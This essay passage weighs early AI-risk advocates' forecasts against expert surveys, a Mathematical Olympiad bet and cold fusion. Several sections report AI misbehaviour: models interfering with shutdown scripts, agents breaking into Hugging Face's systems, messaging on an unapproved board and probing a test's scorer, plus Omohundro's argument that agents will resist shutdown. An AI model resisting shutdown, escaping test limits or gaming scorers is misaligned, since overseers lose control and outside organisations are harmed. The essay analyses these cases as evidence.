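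After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote a comment on what he would change. He would either drop his advice about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it properly, because the examples alone did not support it. He would explain that he had picked the cases that first came to mind after reading old papers and mailing lists, and he might leave out the example about rational choice. He had meant to claim that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky at every stage of his career, but dropped that claim when he realised he might be unable to defend it. He still thought the record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

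### "The price of entry"

Richard Ngo, who had pressed Yudkowsky for advance predictions the year before, disliked the review. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but he thought original thinkers are bound to have mixed records, which he called "the price of entry", and that most people without embarrassing forecasts have never made a big claim. If listeners punish everyone who makes big claims, they will trust cautious people who repeat what other cautious people think. Ngo wanted them to follow the general direction of Yudkowsky's views, but with less confidence.

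Garfinkel replied that being an innovative thinker is different from having reliable probabilities. The first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and may have been early because they were too easily convinced. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, added that anyone who has to spend money needs the probabilities. Suppose a funder is choosing between AI safety and preventing a pandemic that could kill everyone. Preventing the pandemic loses half its value if AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone anyway, and 99% of its value if that chance is 99%.

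Shah was right about funders, and Ngo's advice is better suited to someone deciding what to read. They were also judging different achievements. The early AI risk advocates could be right about whether a question mattered, how the danger would arise, when it would arise, or how likely a catastrophe was, and being right about one of these is weak evidence of being right about another.

### Being early to the question

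The advocates did best at identifying the question. They warned that AI would become powerful and hard to control at a time when few AI researchers took this seriously. A reader who had followed Yudkowsky since about 2003 recalled that even on mailing lists for enthusiasts, many people assumed any advanced AI would automatically be friendly.

But much of the credit belongs to people who came earlier. Alan Turing said in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in *Technological singularity*). Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list a dozen or so writers who had discussed an intelligence explosion or its consequences before them, starting with Turing and Good. Bostrom, who was in Yudkowsky's own circle, saw the problem with goals before Yudkowsky did. In a mailing-list exchange in December 1998, Yudkowsky argued for letting a superintelligent machine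 choose its own morality, and Bostrom answered that a machine could be highly intelligent without having any motive to act morally.

The claim that a question deserves attention can also survive a great many mistakes about the details.

### What the 2008 debate got right

The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky is useful on the details because it recorded both men's expectations before anyone knew the answer. They later published it as a book of more than 700 pages. Neither man foresaw deep learning in anything like its present form, and their track records are mixed.

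| | Yudkowsky expected | Hanson expected | How it looked by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of progress | A few deep insights | Computing power and a great deal of stored knowledge | Closer to Hanson |
| Design | Something fairly simple and general | Many specialised parts | Closer to Yudkowsky |
| Builders | One small team, far ahead | Many teams that copy one another | Closer to Hanson |
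| Pace | A sudden leap when AI can improve itself | Gradual change across the economy | Fast, without the leap so far |

Yudkowsky's defenders emphasise the second row. One kind of network, which a programmer can describe in a few dozen lines of code, now does work that used to need a separate program for every task. Hanson had also spoken well of Cyc, a long effort to type common-sense facts into a computer by hand, and Garfinkel counts that as a clear miss. But training those networks takes vast amounts of data and some of the largest computer installations ever built, so it can't be done in a basement. On the last row, Yudkowsky's supporters can say that the leap is still to come, and nothing that has happened rules it out.

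Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made a more successful forecast about mechanism in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He asked what would happen if someone built a chess-playing robot without special precautions. If the robot could work out that it would win no games while switched off, it would have a reason to resist being switched off, even though nobody had told it to value its own survival. It would also have a reason to break into other people's computers, because it could play better with more of them. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they would appear in advanced goal-seeking systems unless designers acted to prevent them.

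Taken literally, Omohundro's example failed. Programs now play chess far better than any human, and none has tried to avoid being switched off, because they consider only moves on the board. His argument applies to systems that know about the world beyond the board. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported tests in which some language models interfered with a script meant to shut them down before they had finished a task. That looks much more like the behaviour of Omohundro's robot. Few people outside the advocates' circle were predicting such behaviour in 2008, so he deserves real credit, even though he gave no date or probabilities.

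### The agents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had been exchanging messages on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

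These incidents are strong evidence against an old reply to the advocates, that a computer program will only do what its makers want. Nobody at OpenAI wanted this, and the barriers meant to stop it failed. The agents also took unrequested steps because they were useful for something else, the pattern Omohundro described.

The agents' apparent motive was much narrower than the one in the advocates' stories. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. It did not find that they were mainly trying to survive or gain power. Their focus on the scorer isn't surprising, because developers train these systems by rewarding high scores. Someone who thought AI was only as dangerous as other badly tested software could have predicted much the same behaviour. The incidents therefore do little to decide between that view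 and Yudkowsky's, though they favour both over the view that there would be no trouble at all.

The agents were in a hacking test, so they were supposed to break into computers, but not Hugging Face's. They had not rewritten themselves to become far more intelligent, and people noticed the attack within days and moved to contain them. Yudkowsky's prediction is about machines that people can no longer contain, so an incident with weaker ones can't confirm it. It can show that the companies were less careful than they should have been, which was also part of his argument.

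### Dates, and how the experts did

The advocates' early forecasts mostly overestimated the speed of progress. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive in the twentieth century, and Yudkowsky's team did not build one by 2010. Others in the same circle gave later dates. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) reports on a Singularity Institute conference where the question was what such a machine might do by 2030, or by 2050 at the latest.

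Professional AI researchers are the obvious comparison. In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, asked 352 of them when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a school history essay or folding laundry. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked their median answers about six years later. Of the milestones that had come due or already happened, the experts had put six too early and six too late, and only one result fell outside their 90% range. The exception was Angry Birds, where they had been sure that AI would already have beaten the best human players. They had predicted that AI would write a decent history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that year exactly right.

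Then Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers, and their forecasts were badly wrong. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. Some had already happened before the survey. The researchers expected an AI to beat champion poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and, in the judges' view, reached five more milestones that the researchers had put between four and ten years away.

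Alexander suspects that the first group was partly lucky. Many people call a moderately hard problem five or ten years away whenever someone asks them. That answer happened to be about right in 2016 but not in 2022. Between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, half as far as it would have if the researchers had kept giving the same number of years. Their answers also depended heavily on wording. When Grace asked in 2016 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the median answer was 2061, but it was 2138 when she asked about every occupation.

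Some of the longer forecasts from 2016 now look much too cautious. The researchers did not expect AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a hard American mathematics contest for undergraduates, until 2051. More recent forecasts may also be too cautious. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent results on standard tests suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

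So the experts have lately erred in the opposite direction from the young Yudkowsky, expecting advances later than they came. This weakens the argument that outsiders should have deferred to AI researchers about dates, but it doesn't show that the outsiders' dates were accurate. A researcher who underestimates how soon a machine will write a mathematical proof may also still be right about whether that machine is dangerous.

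### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

One forecast comes close to satisfying all the rules for scoring. In late 2021, Yudkowsky was arguing with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected much smoother progress than Yudkowsky did. They looked for a disagreement that the next few years would settle, and found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

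Christiano later spelled out the terms in a comment on a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The system had to exist before the contest and keep to the human time limit of four and a half hours a day. Only complete solutions counted. Its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best. He also admitted that he had first thought gold by 2025 was totally out of reach, and had raised his estimate after looking up old problems and medal thresholds.

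In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. The Olympiad's coordinators marked the answers, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). OpenAI announced the same score for its own system. The result surprised even many of OpenAI's researchers, according to a post that Willison (2025) quotes. Christiano accepted that he had lost.

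| | Chance of gold | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Answering 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

Yudkowsky did better than Christiano, and much better than the superforecasters who had given a similar event a 2.3% chance. But he also thought it probably wouldn't happen, and someone with no opinion who said 50% would have beaten them both. Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit. That is a likelihood ratio of 2, since Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability Christiano had. If no AI had won gold, the ratio in Christiano's favour would have been only 92 to 84, or about 1.1.

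In a second forecast, which people mention less often, Christiano gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at any of the four contests. He also fixed a rule for deciding which problem that was. It would be the sixth, unless the sixth was algebra and the third was combinatorics, in which case it would be the third. The exception mattered in 2024, when a DeepMind system solved the sixth problem but not the third. In 2025 the sixth counted again, and neither company's system solved it. Christiano was right on this forecast, with a squared error of 0.0016, but Yudkowsky had given no number to compare it with.

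The medal also depended on which problems came up. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that five solutions were just enough for gold. The five problems that the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. If one more of the problems had been difficult, Christiano might have won.

He had warned that they would learn little from the bet about deep facts of intelligence, since it mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. The two had also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano did not, so that Yudkowsky could risk a surprising prediction of his own, but they found nothing suitable that would be settled in time. Yudkowsky named some developments that seemed more likely on Christiano's view, such as the world economy doubling within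 four years before the end came, but those may take decades to check.

### The probability nobody can score yet

Events so far do not show whose probability of catastrophe is more accurate. If one person says 5% and another says 95%, the fact that everyone is still alive in 2026 does not show which estimate was better, because neither was about a catastrophe by 2026.

Years without a catastrophe would be evidence against a forecast of one if the danger were the same every year. Someone who put the risk at 10% a year would give five safe years a 59% chance, while someone who put it at 0.1% would give them a 99.5% chance. Five safe years would then favour the lower forecast by about 1.7 to 1. But Yudkowsky expects the catastrophe only after AI passes some level of ability that he can't specify, and until then both he and his critics expect safe years.

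The old forecast about nanotechnology has the same gap. The machines did not arrive by 2010, so the date was wrong, but nobody found out whether they would have been as deadly as the forecaster thought. The listener does know that the forecaster called deliberate misuse a virtual certainty when there had never been a case to learn from. That is a reason to lower any probability he gives now, though it doesn't show by how much.

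## Recruiting mainstream researchers

Nobody can yet test how accurate an estimated probability of catastrophe is, but people with the right training can examine the reasoning behind it. If an outsider persuades some of them, they have checked that reasoning in a way that someone without their training couldn't.

An outsider who tries to recruit mainstream researchers accepts that they may correct him, or do the work better and replace him. A crank has more to lose from that, so willingness to recruit is a sign of good conduct, and an outsider can show it from the first day. Succeeding is better evidence about the claim itself, because it shows that informed people found the case worth their time. But success also depends on other people, and an outsider with a true claim may wait decades for it.

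Advertising for helpers isn't enough to show a willingness to recruit mainstream researchers. On his 2003 page, Yudkowsky invited brilliant programmers to help build the machine he had in mind. His institute went further when it ran research workshops, and further still in 2016, when it let a sceptical funder choose the reviewers of its papers. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect disaster and complained that, after more than twenty years, he was still the one writing it. He plainly wanted a replacement, but he added that a peer would be someone who could write such a list without reading his. This test excludes followers, but it could also exclude an expert who studies the list and decides that half of it is wrong.

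### Cold fusion's distinguished recruits

On 23 March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion on a laboratory bench. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium instead of ordinary hydrogen, using an electrode of palladium, a metal that soaks up hydrogen. They reported that more energy came out as heat than went in as electricity, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

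Nuclei repel one another, so fusion normally needs temperatures of millions of degrees. The lack of radiation was an equally serious problem. About half of ordinary deuterium fusions release a neutron, so one watt of heat from them would come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill someone standing nearby within hours. Fleischmann and Pons were in good health, so if fusion was heating their cells, it had to be a kind that nobody had seen before.

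The claim still attracted distinguished physicists, and *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) describes several of them. Edward Teller, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, told a workshop in October 1989 that the odds were poor but that research should continue for the sake of pure science. Julian Schwinger and Willis Lamb, both Nobel laureates in physics, proposed mechanisms. Schwinger took the Utah result as a working hypothesis without deciding whether it was true, and he resigned from the American Physical Society because its journal's reviewers had treated his paper with contempt. His biographers thought he sympathized with underdogs because physicists had earlier dismissed another of his theories. If they were right, his support came partly from his own experience, which makes it weaker evidence for the claim.

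Most physicists had rejected the claim within months. In a hypothetical profession of 100,000 people, a claim that 99.9% reject still has 100 supporters. They can fill a conference, and one or two may well be famous. A list of recruits is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many equally qualified people looked at the claim and were not persuaded.

In 2004 the US Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers to assess a survey of the evidence for cold fusion, written by researchers in the field. A third were at least somewhat convinced that the experiments showed nuclear reactions, and nearly all thought that funding agencies should consider well-designed proposals. This was much more support than the field's reputation would suggest, but most of the reviewers were unconvinced by fifteen years of research.

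Robert Duncan was the kind of recruit who should count most, because he was an expert in measuring energy, had assumed that cold fusion was long dead, and was not chosen by its advocates. In 2009 the television programme *60 Minutes* asked him to inspect a laboratory in Israel. After two days there he decided that the excess heat was real, and he later worked on cold fusion himself. But he was only one man, and two days is a short time to rule out every error in somebody else's apparatus.

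### The reputation trap

Huw Price, a philosopher of science who co-wrote the 2026 history, thinks cold fusion is in a reputation trap, so disreputable that many other potential recruits have stayed away for fear of losing their own standing. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, argues that the trap makes the rejection of cold fusion circular. Scientists ignore new positive results because they regard cold fusion as pseudoscience, and they regard it as pseudoscience because other laboratories failed to repeat the experiment in 1989. Anyone who asks whether the subject deserves its reputation starts to look unreliable too. When an editor proposed one of Price's articles on cold fusion for an annual collection of Australian science writing, a physicist on the committee vetoed it.

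The biologist Jerry Coyne gave the obvious reply in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015): scientists at first rushed to repeat the cold fusion experiment rather than shunning it, but they failed. Coyne added that whoever confirmed the effect would win a Nobel Prize, so ambitious researchers had a strong incentive to try. Frank Close, an Oxford physicist who had helped with an early attempt at replication, likewise said that scientists stayed away because nobody had independently reproduced the result and there were better things to work on.

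The prize is a weaker incentive than Coyne suggests. A young physicist who thinks the chance of success is one in a thousand will reasonably worry more about finding a job. But Coyne is right that the bad reputation came after the failures, so it can't have caused them.

Price and his co-authors answer that most of the early failures were not true replications, because Fleischmann and Pons had not published enough detail for anyone to copy them. The two chemists reported excess heat in only 10 to 20% of their electrodes. A well-known attempt at MIT tested just one, so it had an 80 to 90% chance of finding nothing even if the effect was real. Other defenders say good replications came later. Chubb (2010) insisted in *Cold fusion and reproducibility* that researchers had reproduced the effects and understood why the early attempts had gone wrong.

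The MIT calculation is correct, but an effect that comes and goes for unknown reasons is very hard to refute. The physicist Norman Ramsey, who co-chaired the Department of Energy's first review in 1989, made this point in a preamble that he threatened to resign over. He wanted to soften a negative report, and he explained that believers could dismiss any failed experiment as one that had merely not worked. Fleischmann and Pons could have settled much of this by giving other laboratories a full protocol in the spring of 1989. Doing so would also have met this marker, by showing that they were willing to let skilled people check their work.

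Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer, was a much worse case. In 2011 he claimed to have a cold fusion reactor that produced useful amounts of heat, but he would not let anyone take it apart. A supposedly independent test seemed to show a lot of excess heat, but Rossi had helped load the fuel and remove it afterwards. One of the testers had long collaborated with him, and most of the others had worked on his devices before. Why Evolution Is True repeats these details from the physicist Ethan Siegel. The testers' scientific credentials made them look like recruits, but Rossi still controlled what they could check. Price had bet on Rossi at long odds, and conceded in 2019 that Rossi had not delivered and that there was evidence of dishonesty.

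### Google looks inside

If fear was keeping scientists from finding good evidence for cold fusion, scientists protected from that fear should have found some. From 2015, Google spent $10 million on a team of about 30 researchers who had no strong opinions about cold fusion and were protected by working in secret.

Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019) reports that the Google-funded team heated 420 samples of nickel powder and found no excess heat in any of them. In other experiments, which ran for weeks at a time, they looked for extra tritium, a product of fusion, and found none. They also tried to pack palladium with deuterium, because some researchers believed that fusion could begin above 0.875 deuterium atoms per palladium atom. They passed that level only twice in several dozen tests. In *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, Berlinguette,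 Munday and colleagues (2019) wrote that their efforts "have yet to yield any evidence of such an effect", though they still thought the subject worth more work.

The result counts against Price's suspicion, although the trouble with the palladium means he could still be right. The project also shows that a recruit can have several motives. The team hoped to learn how metals absorb hydrogen, which matters for storing energy, and developed better instruments for measuring heat. A scientist could reasonably take Google's money for those purposes while thinking that cold fusion was almost certainly an illusion.

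Other funders followed. The European Union gave €5.7 million to one project and nearly €4 million to another, and mentioned Google's experiments in its description of the second. In February 2023 ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for risky energy research, announced $10 million for eight projects, according to Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023). Messinger and colleagues think Google's example also influenced that decision. If they are right, support from the three funders is closer to one endorsement than to three, as with the guru and his followers in Goldman's example. The endorsement was also limited, because ARPA-E's director asked the teams to find out whether the area showed promise or to show conclusively that it did not, according to the announcement, which a society of cold fusion researchers reposted as ISCMNS's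 *U.S. Department of Energy Announces $10mm in Funding to Projects Studying LENR*.

The money has since produced some real physics. Members of the Google group found that loading palladium with deuterium raised the rate of fusion by 15% when they fired a beam of deuterium ions at it. Ball explains in *Has the case for fusion gone cold?* that this doesn't vindicate the Utah experiment, because the beam was already causing fusion and the apparatus used more than ten trillion times as much energy as the fusion released. Berkeley Lab's *When It Comes to Fusion, Materials Matter* describes a later beam experiment, paid for by ARPA-E, on foils of palladium and titanium. At the lowest energies, the fusion rate in some foils was about a quintillion times higher than it would be outside a metal. The rate outside a metal is extremely low, but the increase is still surprising, and the researchers can't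 yet explain it.

Messinger and his co-authors take such developments as a sign that the critics of 1989 very probably threw away some interesting science. They may be right even if Fleischmann and Pons never saw fusion. They openly say that they are interested parties, since two of them belong to a team in the ARPA-E programme. They are less persuasive when they tell readers who think them foolish that this reaction comes from the bad gatekeeping, because any crank could say the same.

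Cold fusion had eminent supporters, kept some trained researchers working on it for more than thirty years and eventually received public funding, without a demonstration that most physicists accept. A claim that is probably false can still attract a few good researchers.

### "A bit flakey"

Price was worried about the reputation of AI risk before he published anything on cold fusion. In the spring of 2012 he was planning the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, and Jaan Tallinn, who was already supporting the Singularity Institute. Price recalls telling Rees that people regarded some of the subjects they wanted to study as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this made the project important, because serious risks might be going unexamined. They decided to use Cambridge's reputation and their own to counter that impression,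 and to find out which neglected risks needed attention and which could safely be left alone.

That was a reasonable plan, but it makes recruitment harder to interpret. If fear keeps people away from a subject, a shortage of recruits is only weak evidence against it. Once a famous university makes the subject respectable, some people will join because of the university, so having many recruits becomes weaker evidence for the subject.

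The centre also grew out of personal contacts. Tallinn had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky. In 2011 he shared a taxi with Price at a conference in Copenhagen and said he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. Price then introduced him to Rees. In 2014 Tallinn helped to found the Future of Life Institute, which organised the most important early meeting between the advocates and mainstream AI researchers. Treating the Singularity Institute, the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute as three groups that noticed the danger independently would therefore count Tallinn three times. Rees is better evidence of independent concern, because he had published a book about threats to civilisation in 2003.

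### From the AAAI panel to Puerto Rico

Mainstream researchers considered the advocates' concerns as early as 2009, when Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, assembled a panel on whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. The panel reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. According to its conclusions, quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), the members were "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". They doubted both that an intelligence explosion would happen and that people would lose control of AI on a large scale, but thought more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems would be useful.

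This was a real failure to recruit. Unlike Maude's imaginary grant-makers, who only stayed silent, the experts had met, looked at the idea and mostly rejected it.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has warned about AI for many years, presents the panel as an example of denial. He dismisses commentators from outside AI safety as non-experts, and most AI researchers as the wrong experts, because building AI is a different skill from making it safe. Other sceptics, he says, have not read the literature or have a conflict of interest. Each complaint is true of some sceptics, and Karnofsky made a similar point about forecasting. Together, however, they leave almost nobody whose disagreement would count except AI safety researchers, who mostly chose that work because they were already worried. Yampolskiy cites a broad consensus in the AI safety community, but that is unsurprising for the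 same reason that cold fusion researchers mostly agree there is something in cold fusion. He concedes that evidence about future superintelligent machines is weaker than evidence about existing systems, so scepticism about such machines is not the same as denial.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom measured how much the choice of experts matters. In 2012 and 2013 they polled four groups about machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents to assume that such machines would exist one day and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad", meaning an existential catastrophe.

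| Group | Replies | Average chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 8% |

The average over everyone who replied was 18%, but two thirds of the replies came from the first two groups, whose members had chosen to attend meetings on the future or the nature of AI. The most cited researchers gave an average of 8%. That is still a startling number for researchers to attach to the success of their own profession, though the 71 who did not reply may have found the question silly.

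In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought many of these people together in Puerto Rico. Afterwards it published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had led the sceptical panel of 2009, and the machine-learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The letter was mild enough for almost anyone in the field to sign. It did not mention extinction, and LeCun later became the most prominent critic of the idea that AI might cause it. His signature shows that safety had become a respectable research topic, but it doesn't show that he had accepted the advocates' argument.

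Elon Musk soon gave the institute $10 million, and nearly 300 teams applied for the first grants. About 37 of them shared roughly $7 million. Some of these researchers had been worried before the grants existed, and others presumably realized they could describe their existing work on reliable software as AI safety. A listener can partly separate the two groups by checking who voiced concern before the funding was available.

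### Signatures and surveys

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much blunter, one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some of the best-known people in the field were now publicly endorsing a concern that the AAAI panel had mostly dismissed fourteen years earlier.

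The sentence contained no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as honestly as someone who put it at 99%. Even a 1% risk is serious, since few people would board an aeroplane with a 1% chance of crashing. Open letters also have the same problem as the list of cold fusion's supporters, because nobody counts the people who read them and decide not to sign.

Surveys avoid some of this by covering a whole population. In Katja Grace's surveys, AI researchers estimated how likely the long-run effect of advanced AI was to be extremely bad, for example human extinction. The median answer was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Of the 2,778 researchers who took part in 2023, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The surveys' forecasts of dates have a mixed record, only about 15% of those invited replied in 2023,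 and worried people may have been keener to answer. Still, between 2016 and 2023 AI went from writing barely coherent text to passing professional exams, and several famous researchers became alarmed, but the median answer didn't change. The surveys give little sign of a mass conversion, and suggest that a good many researchers took the danger seriously before it was common to say so in public.

In 2026 the appeals turned to the speed of development, the subject of the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". In September of that year Hinton and Bengio published a paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that build the most capable systems, so they can see evidence that outsiders can't. Their companies could lose a great deal from a slowdown, but they could also benefit from warnings, which advertise a product's power, and from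 strict rules, which can be harder on smaller rivals. The year's incidents may also have influenced such people, so their concern is better evidence about the AI of 2026 than about the quality of the arguments made in 2008.

### What changed their minds

For that, it helps to know when individual recruits met the arguments and when they changed their minds.

Geoffrey Hinton had heard the case for alarm years before he accepted it. In 2015 Raffi Khatchadourian, a reporter for the *New Yorker*, listened to him talk with Bostrom at a meeting in London. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070, but he thought governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research in that case, Hinton said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", and he continued the work.

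In May 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. He said he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. One reason was that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. Another, from his own field, was that thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it by exchanging the numbers that store it, which brains can't do. He had begun to suspect that digital intelligence was better than the biological kind. None of these reasons came from Yudkowsky or Bostrom. But when Hinton explains why such machines would be dangerous, he says that gaining more control would help a system achieve almost any goal, which is close to what Omohundro argued in 2008.

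Yoshua Bengio gives a similar account. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he expected human-level AI to take several decades and perhaps a century. In 2023 he told the US Senate that it might take only a few years, and probably no more than two decades. He has written that he knew some of the arguments about catastrophe earlier but did not take them seriously enough, partly because it was painful to think that his life's work might do harm. This explanation is believable but calls for a little caution, because people who change their minds often attribute their old view to a psychological failing, whether or not the new one is right.

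Stuart Russell came to the question much sooner. He and Peter Norvig wrote the leading AI textbook, and the first edition, in 1995, ended by asking what would happen if the field succeeded. By 2013 he was telling public audiences that success might be the biggest event in human history and possibly the last. His main worry was that a capable enough machine will pursue the fixed objective its engineers give it, even if they have specified it badly. He traces this worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Deep learning had started to succeed by 2013, so progress may have influenced Russell somewhat, but the chatbots of that time could not have alarmed anyone.

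Russell is therefore the best evidence that the early arguments could persuade an expert on their own merits. He knew the technical literature as well as anyone, and he became worried before the large grants arrived, including the roughly $5.6 million Open Philanthropy gave in 2016 to start his research centre at Berkeley. His case adds little to Yudkowsky's personal authority, since Wiener and Good had made the central points before Yudkowsky was born. But the 2009 edition of the textbook cited Yudkowsky, so its authors had at least read him and thought him worth mentioning.

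A listener can learn more from Hinton and Bengio about how soon very capable machines might arrive. The early advocates could explain why such a machine would be dangerous if it had the wrong goal, but most AI researchers thought the machines were too distant to worry about. Later progress at companies and laboratories, not the advocates' work, supplied the missing evidence that they might be closer. Money is unlikely to explain either man's concern. Hinton gave up a senior post at 75, though he was rich enough to afford it.

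### The people who were not persuaded

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and he had access to much the same evidence. In June 2023 he told the BBC that the idea of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". He argues that the wish to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, not from intelligence. He also thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. He expects engineers to build better systems with safety limits in their objectives, and to improve them gradually as they did with jet engines.

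His point about evolution doesn't rebut Omohundro's example of the chess robot, and his confidence in engineering looks less justified after the attack on Hugging Face. But he may be right that future systems will work differently. Three people who shared a prize for their work on deep learning have split two to one on the question, so expertise in the field evidently doesn't settle it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is harder to put on either side. He has argued for years that language models are unreliable and that making them larger will not produce general intelligence. But in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He was worried mainly about misinformation, crime and careless use, and thought human extinction unlikely. It would be wrong to count his signature as support for Yudkowsky, or his doubts about language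 models as evidence that he considers AI safe.

Most of the recruits also reject Yudkowsky's near-certainty of catastrophe. Bengio has put the chance of a catastrophe at around 20%, and the median in Grace's surveys is 5%. Moving from that median (odds of 1 to 19) to 95% (odds of 19 to 1) would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of 361. The people in a good position to judge have seen the same arguments, and most have not found them nearly that strong.

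Hinton usually gives a figure of 10 to 20%. In 2024 he said that his own estimate was above 50%, but that he gave a lower figure in public because people he respected thought the danger was smaller. He was keeping two probabilities, as Lewis recommends, whether or not he had read Lewis.

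## Combining the markers, and how cranks can imitate them

A stranger's claim is still improbable when only one marker is present. All four together are much better evidence, provided that they are independent and that cranks haven't learned to imitate them.

### Why four markers may be worth only two

Of the 100,000 imaginary outsiders, 100 are right. Suppose each of the four markers appears in half of the outsiders who are right and a tenth of those who are wrong, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 5. If the markers are independent, the four ratios multiply to 625, and an outsider who shows all four markers has about a 38% chance of being right, up from 0.1%.

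The markers are independent if, among outsiders who are wrong, showing one marker doesn't make showing another more likely, and the same is true among outsiders who are right. The chance that an outsider who shows the markers is right falls sharply if the markers overlap so much that together they give only as much information as two independent ones, or if cranks learn to show each marker four times in ten.

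| Assumption | Right outsiders with all four markers | Wrong outsiders with all four | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers are independent | about 6 of 100 | about 10 of 99,900 | 38% |
| Markers are worth only two | 25 of 100 | 999 of 99,900 | 2.4% |
| Cranks have learned the markers | about 6 of 100 | about 2,560 of 99,900 | 0.24% |

Even when the markers are independent, 94 of the 100 outsiders who are right lack at least one of them. A listener who required all four would miss nearly every pioneer, so the markers are more useful for deciding whom to hear first than for ruling people out.

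Real markers are unlikely to be independent, because money, education and fluency help with all of them. Money pays for time to answer critics, a quantitative model, and workshops where mainstream researchers can meet the outsider. Education teaches people how to word a forecast and introduces them to professors. Fluency helps even with a track record, since a good writer can argue that a failed forecast was nearly right. If one wrong outsider in a hundred has enough of these advantages to show every marker, that would produce the 999 in the table.

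One marker can also lead to another. A statistician who joins an outsider can supply the numbers and answer the technical critics, so a listener who counts the recruit, the numbers and the answers as separate successes may be counting one person's contribution three times. It helps to ask whether a marker would have been there without the money or the recruit. Callendar did his own calculations in his spare time, which makes them better evidence about him than a commissioned report would have been.

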